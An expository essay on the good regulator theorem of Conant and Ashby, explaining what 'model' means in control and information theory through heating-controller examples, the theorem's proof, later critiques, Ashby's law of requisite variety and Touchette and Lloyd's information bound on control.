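# Whether a good regulator must model its environment: what "model" means in control and information theory

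## The question and the terms needed to follow it

The claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby offered a mathematical proof of this claim, now called the good regulator theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator here is anything whose actions help determine an outcome that must stay within bounds. Their examples include an airport control tower and the brain of a hunter shooting at a pheasant.

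In 1970 engineers were already modelling air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the movement of money between banking centres. They did so because a model might help, but a sponsor could always object that another method would do as well. Conant and Ashby wanted to end that argument by moving model-making "from optional to compulsory". They had a larger hope for the study of the brain. Others had suggested modelling its surroundings as only one possible way the brain might work. If regulation requires a model, and the brain regulates for its owner's survival, then the brain must model its environment and physiologists know what to look for. Conant and Ashby called this a "theoretical neurology". They compared it with the use of hydraulics to study the heart, where engineers can measure how well a heart pumps because they know what a pump ought to do.

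The paper had been cited over 1,700 times by 2024, according to Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) traces its influence through control theory into present-day cognitive science, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* includes Crutchfield's commentary on it, *Requisite Complexity*. Some writers still accept the claim literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, rejects an argument from the theorem to machine consciousness but grants "entirely" that regulation needs an internal model.

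Others think Conant and Ashby did not show that a good regulator must model its environment. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that theirs might be the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, reports complaints that they defined both "model" and "goodness" too loosely. Virgo and colleagues point out that in artificial life, a field whose researchers build simple lifelike agents, many agents do their tasks with no apparent model. In brief, Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators acts as a function of the system's state. Whether that makes the regulator a model of the system depends on what one means by "model".

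### A heating controller

In a simplified version of the thermostat example in Harwood's explanation, the regulator is a controller that heats a house. The state of the system, S, is whether the night is cold or mild. The regulator's observation, X, is a low or high reading from a thermometer on the outer wall. Its action, R, is to turn the heater on or off. State and action together determine the outcome, Z, which is whether the room is comfortable, too cold or too warm. In this example, "comfortable" means between 19 and 25 °C, the range in an example by Virgo and colleagues, and the room stays in that range on a cold night only with the heater on, and on a mild night only with it off.

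A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation, such as "low reading, heater on; high reading, heater off". Since a policy may involve chance, its general form is a table of conditional probabilities, P(R|X), which gives the probability of each action R given each observation X. If the entry for "on" given "low" is 0.9, the controller switches the heater on nine times in ten when the reading is low. A policy is deterministic if every entry is 0 or 1. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that saying a regulator "chooses" its action is only an intuitive way of talking about this table.

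Some randomness doesn't affect performance. If the house has two identical heaters and the controller tosses a coin to decide which one to run, the room ends up at the same temperature either way. Conant and Ashby called such regulators unnecessarily complex and left them out of their conclusion. Virgo and colleagues point out that this exclusion doesn't match the phrase "every good regulator" in the paper's title.

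Most wall thermostats work differently, because they measure the room itself and react once the temperature has drifted. A commenter on Harwood's 2025 post objected on these grounds that a real thermostat regulates without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem does not cover it. Conant and Ashby had considered such devices. They argued that a wall thermostat still receives information about the weather, but late and through the room. They gave the example of a cow. If her blood cools, a centre in her brain raises heat production in the muscles and liver. But if someone blows icy air past her, her skin senses the cold first, and her temperature rises without having fallen at all. They considered waiting for the error a primitive method, because some error must then always occur.

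The commenter is right that the bare scheme of state, observation, action and outcome doesn't include time or a path from Z back to R. Harwood accepted that it is a toy model. He pointed to the internal model principle, a separate result in control theory, for continuous systems that run over time.

### Probability and information

No thermometer is perfect. Suppose this one reads low on nine cold nights in ten, and also on one mild night in ten, so that P(low|cold) = 0.9 and P(low|mild) = 0.1. The useful question runs the other way: given a low reading, how likely is a cold night? The answer belongs to the posterior distribution, P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given the observation. Bayes' rule supplies it:

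P(cold|low) = P(low|cold) P(cold) / [P(low|cold) P(cold) + P(low|mild) P(mild)]

If cold and mild nights are equally common, this comes to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If only one night in ten is cold, the same thermometer reading gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The posterior is also called the belief distribution. Harwood warns against reading much into such words, since nothing requires the regulator to have a belief or update one. For example, an engineer could calculate P(S|X) for a house whose controller is just a switch.

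Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) intuitively interprets entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the result, which is one for the fair coin and none for the other. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Learning the result of a single toss of this coin still takes one question, but over long runs, well-chosen questions about many tosses at once bring the average close to 0.47 per toss.

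Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful when it makes H(Z) as small as the situation allows. Suppose again that cold and mild nights are equally common. With the heater always on, the room is comfortable half the time and too warm the other half, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If a controller follows the imperfect thermometer, the room is comfortable on 90% of nights, too cold on 5% and too warm on 5%, and the entropy is 0.57 bits. A controller with perfect knowledge of the weather would reduce it to 0. Entropy doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. In an example Harwood repeats from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, a thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty scores almost perfectly. Wentworth prefers to judge regulators by expected utility, the average of a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

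Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another. For the state and the observation it is

I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

where H(S|X) is the entropy that remains in S, on average, once one knows X. Before anyone reads the thermometer, the weather has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the reading is worth 0.53 bits. A perfect thermometer would be worth the full bit and one stuck on "low" would be worth nothing.

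### What might count as a model

Conant and Ashby knew that "model" is hard to define. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model, but a relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, a subway map may keep only the connections, and electrons flowing through a net of conductors can model the groundwater of Arizona. They found no natural boundary between models and other things. They even conceded that adjusting the definitions might seem to make almost any assertion true, including their own title.

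They started from an idea in algebra. A homomorphism is a map from one structure to another that preserves the structure but may merge states. For example, a 24-hour clock maps onto a 12-hour clock, with both 3:00 and 15:00 becoming 3. Moving the first clock forward five hours and then translating gives the same result as translating and then moving the second clock forward five hours. In symbols, if h is the map and + adds hours on each clock, h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b). A map that merges nothing is an isomorphism, like the one between a 24-hour dial and a 24-hour digital display. In this sense, a model is a copy, possibly a coarse one. Virgo and colleagues call this "being" a model, in contrast to "having" one, where the regulator's internal states encode beliefs about the environment.

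Much of the later dispute is between two further senses of "model", which Harwood compared after proving a version of the theorem himself. In the input sense, a regulator models its environment if it takes in information about that environment and uses it to choose an action. Harwood calls this sense "slightly trivial". A wire from the thermometer to the heater's switch would qualify. The best policy may not even vary with the reading. If the heater were too weak to overheat the room on a mild night, "always on" would be a perfect policy, and the function from observation to action would be constant.

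In the belief sense, which Harwood takes from Wentworth, a regulator has a model if its decision depends on its observations X only through the posterior distribution P(S|X). Such a regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior, discarded X and decided from the distribution alone. With a single thermometer, every policy meets this condition, because low and high readings give different posteriors.

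Suppose a second thermometer, on the roof, is as reliable as the one on the wall and makes independent errors. When both read low, the probability of a cold night is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. When they disagree, it is 0.5, whichever of them reads low. Suppose also that a controller turns the heater on when only the wall thermometer reads low, but leaves it off when only the roof thermometer does. The controller has a model in the input sense, because it takes in information and uses it, but not in the belief sense, because it responds differently to two observations that give the same posterior probability of a cold night.

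The belief sense can therefore exclude a controller only where different observations lead to the same posterior. Even there, it admits some odd cases, such as a controller that ignores both thermometers. That controller's action never varies, so it cannot vary with anything besides the posterior.

Ruffini gives another definition of "model", under which a regulator contains a model of the world if the shortest computer program that describes the world becomes shorter once the regulator is known. This definition does not refer to copying or belief.

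### Behaviour and structure

A behavioural claim is about which actions follow which inputs, while a structural claim is about what the regulator stores or computes internally. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on a research wiki, illustrates the distinction with x + x and 2x, which give the same answer for every x by different operations. Quicksort and bubblesort likewise put a list in the same order by different steps.

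The house with two thermometers could have either of two controllers. One has a chip that uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a cold night and turns the heater on when that probability is at least 0.5. The other has a table with four rows, one for each pair of readings, with "off" in the row where both are high and "on" in the rest. Someone watching the heater couldn't tell which controller was installed, but the table contains no number that represents the probability of a cold night.

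Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem*, treats lookup tables like this one as an obvious obstacle to inferring structure from good performance. He also sees a way round it, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and so grows exponentially with time. If the controller's action depended on both thermometers over the last ten nights, the table would need 4¹⁰ rows, more than a million. A limit on the regulator's size can therefore exclude designs that would pass a performance test.

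Harwood says his own theorem is behavioural, meaning that a good regulator has the same input-output behaviour as one that models the distribution over states. Wentworth reads the 1970 result in the same way, and went on to look for conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The difference matters for what Conant and Ashby hoped for. A physiologist needs a structural claim, that the regulator contains a model, to justify searching the brain for one. An engineer who wants proof that building a model is compulsory also needs a structural claim, because a behavioural theorem permits any design that produces the right actions.

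The value of a regulator theorem depends on its definition of "model", its assumptions, and whether its conclusion is about behaviour or structure. A theorem can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Virgo and colleagues, for example, assume very little beyond a minimal definition of regulation and conclude that every good regulator has a model, but they allow that the model may be trivial.

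## Conant and Ashby: the regulator's action as a function of the system's state

### Five parts and a measure of success

Conant and Ashby took their picture of regulation from a five-part scheme Sommerhoff published in 1950. Disturbances, D, tend to drive events off course. At an airport, they include snow, changing demand and mechanical emergencies. They act on the system, whose states, S, include the positions of aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The regulator's actions, R, are events in the control tower. State and action together determine the outcome, Z, which can be anything that happens at the airport, and G is the set of good outcomes. The same scheme describes a hunter shooting at a pheasant. D includes the bird's angle of approach, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. S is the motion of bird and gun, R is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and G contains the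 outcomes where the shot hits the bird.

Let φ(d) be the state that a disturbance d produces, ρ(d) the regulator's action when d occurs, and ψ(r, s) the outcome of action r in state s. A regulator is good if, for every disturbance d,

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G

In Conant and Ashby's scheme, the variables need not be numbers, and nothing has to be linear or continuous. The variables can also include values from earlier times, so the scheme covers regulators with memory.

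So far "good" has had its ordinary meaning, but the theorem does not use G. Conant and Ashby mention two other ways to judge a regulator. One is by how small it keeps the root-mean-square error, if outcomes are numbers. The other is by how small it keeps the entropy H(Z). They chose entropy because it works even when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net or the chain of amino acids that a ribosome makes. They expected the two would usually agree, because both are zero when the outcome never varies, but allowed that a mathematician could devise cases where the two measures differ.

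Entropy depends on how often each outcome occurs, not on how far apart the outcomes are. A room that alternates between 19 and 21 °C has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a room that alternates between 5 and 35 °C.

### The definition of "model" they settled on

Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary around models in everyday use, so they tried the mathematician's notion of isomorphism. They found no single definition there either, because the word has a fixed meaning in group theory, where it began, but many meanings elsewhere. For two machines with internal states, one definition requires that corresponding inputs, starting from corresponding states, lead to corresponding states and outputs. This requirement differs depending on whether one translates states and inputs separately or with a single joint map. Another definition treats the machines as black boxes and compares only their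 inputs and outputs.

They settled on a relation of the black-box kind. Suppose the system and the regulator receive the same input i, and that the system responds with the event σ(i) and the regulator with the action ρ(i). The regulator is a model of the system if there is a function h such that

ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i

If a function h gives the regulator's action for each event in the system, then in Conant and Ashby's words the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". Such an h exists exactly when the regulator never responds differently to two inputs that produce the same event in the system. This condition is weak because the regulator may respond the same way to different events, and its inner workings need not resemble the system at all.

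The abstract of the 1970 paper makes a stronger claim, that the regulator must be "isomorphic with the system", and an isomorphism never merges distinct states. Some readers have taken the result in this stronger form. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define a "world model", says that Conant and Ashby interpreted their theorem as requiring an isomorphic model. The paper adopts the idea of isomorphism for its own definition but does not rely on the theorem, partly because the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

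### The theorem and its proof

John Baez, a mathematical physicist, got stuck reading the 1970 paper. He complained that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion, so he worked out his own guess at what the theorem should be. By 2024, a request on Stack Exchange for a rigorous proof had gone unanswered for about five years. But the mathematics is short once the assumptions are listed together.

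Suppose there are finitely many states, actions and outcomes. The states occur with fixed probabilities p(S). The outcome is ψ(R, S), so that state and action together leave nothing to chance. The regulator's policy is a table P(R|S), with states in place of observations. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z). The theorem is then:

*The simplest optimal regulator acts according to a function h from S to R.*

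In other words, in each state it takes one action with probability 1. Most of the work goes into a lemma:

*Under an optimal policy, all the actions that the regulator sometimes takes in a given state lead to the same outcome.*

The lemma rests on a property of entropy. Suppose two outcomes have probabilities a and b, with a at least as large as b, and an amount δ of probability moves from the rarer outcome to the commoner one. The entropy changes at the rate

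dH/dδ = log₂[(b − δ)/(a + δ)]

This is negative for any δ between 0 and b, because b − δ is then smaller than a + δ. Making the two probabilities more unequal therefore always lowers the entropy, however many other outcomes there are. This follows from the concavity of entropy. For a coin, the plot of entropy against the probability of heads is an arch that peaks when the coin is fair.

Suppose the lemma is false. Then there is an optimal regulator that, in some state s that actually occurs, sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let z₁ be the outcome with the higher overall probability across all states (if they tie, either will do). If the regulator instead takes r₁ whenever it would have taken r₂ in state s, then p(s)P(r₂|s) of probability moves from z₂ to z₁, and the probabilities of all other outcomes stay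 the same. This lowers the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was optimal, so the lemma is true.

One more step leads from the lemma to the theorem. In each state, an optimal regulator may still choose at random among several actions, but by the lemma they all lead to the same outcome. Giving one of these actions probability 1 and the others probability 0 therefore changes neither the outcome in that state nor H(Z). Once this is done for every state, P(R|S) contains only ones and zeros, so it defines a function h from states to actions. Conant and Ashby called this the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense".

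Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal policies produce the same probabilities p(Z), because other cases would complicate the proof without essentially changing it. Neither step of the proof uses this assumption, since the lemma holds for any optimal policy and the second step does not change that policy's outcomes.

### A worked table

Harwood illustrates the proof with three states, three actions and three outcomes. In this version of his example, the states are equally likely, and each cell gives the outcome of taking one action in one state.

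| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

Consider a regulator that tosses a fair coin between r₁ and r₂ in state s₁, takes r₂ in s₂ and takes r₃ in s₃. States s₂ and s₃ always lead to z₁, and s₁ leads to it half the time. The probability of z₁ is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and z₃ has the remaining 1/6. The entropy is

H(Z) = (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits

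The lemma implies that this regulator can't be optimal, because its two actions in s₁ lead to different outcomes. The proof also shows that shifting probability towards z₁, the more common outcome, improves the regulator. If it takes r₁ three times in four, the entropy falls to 0.41 bits. If it always takes r₁, the outcome is always z₁ and the entropy is 0.

Suppose the improved regulator tosses a coin between r₂ and r₃ in state s₂. Both lead to z₁, so the entropy stays at 0 and the policy is still optimal. The second step removes this kind of randomness. If the regulator always chooses r₂ in s₂, each state has its own action and h is an isomorphism, in the bare sense that it merges no states. If it always chooses r₃, h merges s₂ with s₃. Both are simplest optimal regulators by Conant and Ashby's standard, so the abstract's claim that such a regulator must be isomorphic with the system is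 false even in this example. The first regulator's action carries 1.58 bits about the state, and the second's carries 0.92.

A third function does equally well. If the regulator takes r₃ in s₁, r₁ in s₂ and r₂ in s₃, the outcome is always z₂, and the entropy is again 0. The measure does not favour z₁ over z₂. Optimal policies can therefore produce different probabilities p(Z) here. Conant and Ashby had assumed that this does not happen, but the theorem still holds.

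Conant and Ashby concluded from their result that the search for the best regulator need only cover functions from S to R. With three states and three actions, there are 3³ = 27 such functions to check, whereas there are infinitely many policies that involve chance. In this table, three of the 27 reach zero entropy.

Conant and Ashby also remarked that if p(S) changes slowly, the best function h will change with it, so a changing system needs a changing model. Harwood writes that a different p(S) won't change which regulator is optimal. He is right about tables like the one above, because if a function leads to the same outcome in every state, the outcome has zero entropy however likely each state is. In general, though, Conant and Ashby are right. Suppose that s₂ always leads to z₁ and s₃ always leads to z₂, whatever the regulator does, while in s₁ the regulator can bring about either. If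 the probabilities of s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the regulator should choose z₁ in s₁, because the outcome then has an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit if it chooses z₂. If s₂ and s₃ exchange probabilities, it should choose z₂.

### Optimal regulators that are not models

The regulator that chooses its action in s₂ by a harmless coin toss is optimal, but its action is not a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex and granted that they are not models of the system.

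Minimal entropy does not rule out the coin, though. Conant and Ashby add simplicity as a second requirement, but success is the only one of the two that they could claim a brain needs for its owner to survive. In their abstract, they limit the claim to a brain that is "successful and efficient", but by the end of the paper they write that the brain "must" model its environment and that this can no longer be questioned. To reach that conclusion from the theorem, they would have to show that brains avoid randomness even when it doesn't worsen their performance.

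In the proof, "simple" also has a narrow meaning: the regulator's choice involves no chance. A regulator that does a million unnecessary calculations before taking r₁ is as simple in this sense as a wire, provided it always takes r₁.

These qualifications have not spread widely. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists works in psychology and neuroscience that cite the theorem or a related result. It also lists a guide for new graduate students in robotics that cites both as showing that learning an optimal policy means learning a model. The paper reports limited discussion of the theorem itself, such as Baez's, but no detailed treatment.

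### What the regulator already knows

The regulator responds to disturbances in the hunter example, but in the proof its policy is P(R|S), so it responds to the system's state, which it always knows exactly. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby explain one problem and then solve another without mentioning the change. Conant and Ashby saw leaving the regulator's inputs unspecified as an advantage, because it let them apply the theorem both to regulators that sense a disturbance directly and to those that wait for an error.

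If the regulator receives the system's state S and the best policy is to copy it, the regulator can be an identity function and still count as a model, however complex the system is. Wentworth finds this notion of a model "rather silly". Conant and Ashby could answer that an exact copy is as good a model as anyone could want, but their proof assumes that the regulator already has the state. People who model air traffic, by contrast, have to work out the aircraft's positions from radar and radio.

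Wentworth shows that the theorem still holds if the regulator observes X instead of S, as long as X determines S. For example, if a night counts as cold below 10 °C, an accurate outdoor thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree has hundreds of possible readings, but each corresponds to only one of the two states. Any policy P(R|X) then results in some P(R|S). The regulator can also achieve any P(R|S) it could before, by working out S from X. The lowest possible entropy is therefore the same, and the lemma still applies.

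The last step of the proof also has to remove variation that isn't random. Suppose the house has two identical heaters, and the controller runs one when the reading is 3.1 °C and the other when it is 3.2 °C. The reading determines the action, but the action still isn't a function of whether the night is cold or mild. One has to count this variation as unnecessary complexity too. Once it is gone, the regulator acts as if it had first worked out S and then discarded X. This describes only the regulator's behaviour, since its wiring may run straight from reading to action.

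Wentworth suspects that this is what Conant and Ashby originally meant, and their five-part picture supports him. In that picture, the disturbance d produces both the state φ(d) and the action ρ(d). If the regulator observes d in full, its observation determines the state, which is the condition the repair requires. A real hunter can't observe every gust of wind. If the observation X leaves the state S uncertain, the best action depends on how probable each state is, and that case requires a different theorem.

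The note *good regulator theorem* (2021) raises a different objection, which comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In that field a model predicts what each possible action would lead to, whereas Conant and Ashby's h is only a policy. In the table above, a model in the reinforcement-learning sense would hold all nine cells, which give the outcome of every action in every state. The function h holds only three actions, one for each state, and no outcomes. A regulator could follow h perfectly without any means of predicting what would happen if it did something else.

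Some reinforcement-learning methods build a predictive model, and others, called model-free, learn actions directly. According to the note, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first kind, because a model-free method that finds the best policy has found everything that Conant and Ashby call a model. People nevertheless often cite the theorem in favor of methods that build a predictive model.

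### Steady but bad outcomes

A small change to the heated-house example shows how little the theorem can require. Suppose the heater also has a "full" setting, which overheats the room whatever the weather.

| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Off | too cold | comfortable |
| On | comfortable | too warm |
| Full | too warm | too warm |

Suppose cold and mild nights are equally common, and a heater's controller knows which kind each night is. If it switches the heater on when the night is cold and off when it is mild, the room is always comfortable and H(Z) = 0. If it leaves the heater at "full" every night, the room is always too warm and H(Z) is also 0. Both policies are optimal and deterministic. The constant policy is a function of the state, just as f(x) = 5 is a function of x, so it too makes the controller a "model" of the weather. Under the constant policy, the controller's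 action carries 0 bits about the weather, while under the other policy it carries 1 bit. Harwood grants that a regulator's action can sometimes carry information about the state, but doesn't think it sensible to call a constant regulator a model.

Minimising entropy can even favour the bad policy outright. A controller that follows the imperfect thermometer usually keeps the room comfortable but has an entropy of 0.57 bits, while "full" still has an entropy of 0. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a similar example, in which streets tend to fill with garbage and a regulator can't always prevent it. A regulator that does nothing ensures that the streets are always full of garbage, which makes it a "good regulator". *good regulator theorem* makes the same point with an agent that can always reach the same final state by closing its eyes.

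Another commenter replied that "good" here means good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby explicitly define success as minimal H(Z). That is a fair defence of the theorem as mathematics, but it doesn't support their conclusion about the brain. An animal needs its blood at a particular temperature to survive, and a steady temperature can still be fatal.

Wentworth, in a more ambitious reply, argued that maximising expected utility can be turned into minimising entropy by choosing a suitable outcome variable. He shifted the utilities so that none was positive, then replaced each outcome with a series of coin tosses whose entropy in bits equals the absolute value of its utility, so that worse outcomes produce more entropy. For example, an outcome with a utility of −3 becomes three tosses of a fair coin, and a biased coin can supply any fraction of a bit.

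This construction doesn't quite work as it stands. Suppose a comfortable room has a utility of 0, and so gets no coin tosses, while an overheated room has a utility of −1 and gets one. If the room is comfortable half the time and overheated the other half, the new variable has three values (no toss, heads and tails) with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the room is always overheated, the entropy is 1 bit, so minimizing entropy selects the room with the lower expected utility. In the first case, one of the 1.5 bits comes from uncertainty about whether the room will be comfortable or overheated, and the construction doesn't account for this.

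A third commenter found an exact correction, which adjusts the number of tosses for each outcome by the logarithm of that outcome's probability. Oddly, the number of tosses then depends on the policy one is trying to choose. A cruder remedy is to multiply all the utilities by a large number. With ten tosses for an overheated room, the two policies have entropies of 6 and 10 bits, which puts them in the right order.

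Neither remedy repairs the 1970 proof, as Wentworth conceded. The proof requires the state and action to determine the outcome, which they don't if the outcome also depends on coin tosses. Counting the tosses as part of the state would meet this requirement, but the regulator would then know how they land before it acts. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the requirement and lets the outcome be partly random.

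*Good regulator theorem* proposes replacing the goal of minimal entropy with that of maximising the probability of reaching a chosen state, and suggests that the theorem should still apply. It does, and the proof becomes almost trivial. In each state, the regulator takes an action that reaches the goal if there is one, and any fixed action if there isn't. This policy is a function from states to actions, and no policy reaches the goal more often. The same argument works for expected utility, with the regulator taking the action of highest utility in each state. Conant and Ashby needed their lemma because, under minimal entropy, the best action in one state may depend on which outcomes are common in the others.

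If the goal is comfort, leaving the heater at "full" is no longer optimal in this house. A constant policy can still be optimal in others, such as the house whose heater is too weak to overheat it on a mild night. Whether a regulator must vary its action therefore depends on the problem. In the table with three states, no action leads to the same outcome in every state, so a regulator that brings the entropy to zero must act differently in at least two of them. The least informative function that achieves zero entropy assigns the same action to s₂ and s₃, and its action still carries 0.92 bits about the state.

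## How much information a regulator must take in

The minimum of 0.92 bits came from checking one table. Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't provide a general way to find such a minimum, but an older law of Ashby's and a later bound from physics do. Both concern the amount of information, whatever form it takes inside the regulator.

### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used a game to introduce what he called the law of requisite variety. *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* (2020) reproduces the game. Two players, D and R, share a table of letters. D picks a row, and R, knowing the row, picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. D's move stands for a disturbance, and R's move stands for the regulator's action.

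The law holds for tables in which no outcome occurs twice in a column. In other words, under any single action, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes. Suppose such a table has twelve rows and three columns. Whatever R's strategy, R must answer at least four of the rows with the same column, and those four rows give four different outcomes. R therefore can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/3 = 4. If V is the variety of each quantity, meaning the logarithm of the number of values it can take, then

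V(Z) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

In the heated house, "on" and "off" each lead to different outcomes on cold and mild nights, so the condition holds, and a controller with only those settings needs both to keep the outcome constant. The "full" setting breaks the condition because it overheats the room in any weather, so that action alone keeps the outcome constant. The three-state table also breaks the condition, since r₃ leads to z₁ in both s₂ and s₃. There, a regulator can reach a single outcome with just r₁ and r₃, whereas it would need three actions if the law applied.

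Popular statements of the law tend to omit this condition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* treats it as always true, reasoning that a regulator that reacts in the same way to two disturbances will get two different results. The page partly makes up for this by subtracting a further term for buffering, such as a house's insulation, which reduces variety by a constant amount however the regulator reacts.

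Variety of action also differs from information. A controller that tosses coins to choose among four actions has 2 bits of variety, but its actions carry no information about the disturbance. This difference doesn't matter in the game, because R always sees the row. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a second reading of the law, in which the available information limits how much appropriate selection a regulator can perform. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby similarly related his law to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

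### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

In 2000 the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd found a limit of this kind that needs no condition on the table. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared two kinds of controller. A blind (or "open-loop") controller acts without observing the system, like a hand brake. A feedback (or "closed-loop") controller observes the system first. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any single action can achieve blindly, whatever the probabilities of the states. The bound is

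H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R)

So feedback can lower the entropy by at most B plus the number of bits that the regulator's action carries about the state. Touchette and Lloyd took Z to be the system's state after the action, but the argument works for any outcome that depends on the state and the action, even if that outcome is also partly random.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gave a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the regulator takes a particular action r. On those occasions the states have the distribution P(S|r), and the action transforms that distribution just as it would if the regulator were blind. It therefore can't lower the entropy by more than B:

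H(Z|r) ≥ H(S|r) − B

Averaging over all the actions gives H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R) − B. Someone who doesn't know the action is, on average, at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, so H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R). Putting these together,

H(Z) ≥ H(S|R) − B = H(S) − I(S;R) − B

which is the bound in another order. If the outcome involves no chance and no action merges two states, as in Ashby's tables, then B is zero and H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(S;R). This is the law of requisite variety with information in place of the variety of actions.

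The phrase "whatever the probabilities of the states" in the definition of B is essential. Suppose four states are equally likely and the regulator has two actions.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| r₂ | z₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₁ |

Either action, taken blindly, leaves an entropy of 1.5 bits, a reduction of 0.5. A regulator that reads one bit, whether the state is in the first pair or the second, can take r₁ for the first pair and r₂ for the second. It then always reaches z₁, a reduction of 2 bits, so one bit of information has improved the result by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds because r₁ would remove a whole bit if s₁ and s₂ were the only possible states, which makes B = 1. However, Touchette and Lloyd wrote in their first abstract that each bit gathered can lower the entropy by at most one bit more than control without that information. That is false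 for this table unless the blind controller may start from the distribution that gives it the largest reduction.

### Two bits

Suppose the system is two fair bits, so H(S) = 2, and the regulator can flip either bit, both or neither. Each of these four actions only rearranges the four states, so a blind regulator removes no entropy (B = 0). Touchette and Lloyd proved that no random mixture of blind actions does better than the best single one, so flipping at random doesn't help either.

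If the regulator reads the first bit and flips it when it is 1, the first bit always ends up as 0 and the second remains fair, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The action carries exactly 1 bit about the state, so the regulator has reached the limit. If it reads and corrects both bits, the entropy falls to 0. It could also read only whether the two bits agree, and flip the second if they don't. The result is then 00 or 11 with equal probability, so the entropy again falls by 1 bit, although the regulator's reading is independent of each bit alone.

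A regulator can also use information without reducing entropy. Suppose it reads the first bit but uses it to decide whether to flip the second. Its action still carries 1 bit of information about the state, but afterwards all four states are still equally likely, so the entropy remains 2 bits.

Finally, the regulator could have a device that resets both bits to 0. It reads nothing, so I(S;R) = 0, yet the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0. The bound allows this because B = 2. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about a single bit, where the regulator needs information only because flipping never merges two states. Resetting the bits requires no knowledge of them, but by Landauer's principle, which links erasing information to heat, the entropy they lose must pass to the controller or its surroundings.

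Touchette and Lloyd compare a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by observing its molecules. Crutchfield also combines physics with cybernetics. His commentary revisits the 1970 paper in light of nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics. He presents complex-systems research as a revival and extension of cybernetics, and cites a 2017 paper he wrote with Boyd and Mandal on the thermodynamics of requisite variety.

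### When a regulator falls short of the bound

The house with one imperfect thermometer shows how a regulator can lose part of its information. Neither "on" nor "off" gives the same outcome in both kinds of weather, so B = 0. The reading carries 0.53 bits about the weather, but the controller that follows it lowers the outcome's entropy only from 1 bit to 0.57, a reduction of 0.43. The missing 0.1 bit, which is the gap between H(Z) and H(Z|R) in the proof, is information that the outcome still carries about the action. A room that is too cold shows that the heater was off, and one that is too warm shows that it was on.

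*Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that, in a series of measurements, only new information lowers the entropy further, so correlated readings lower it less than independent ones. For example, if the outdoor thermometer makes the same error all night, a second reading adds no information.

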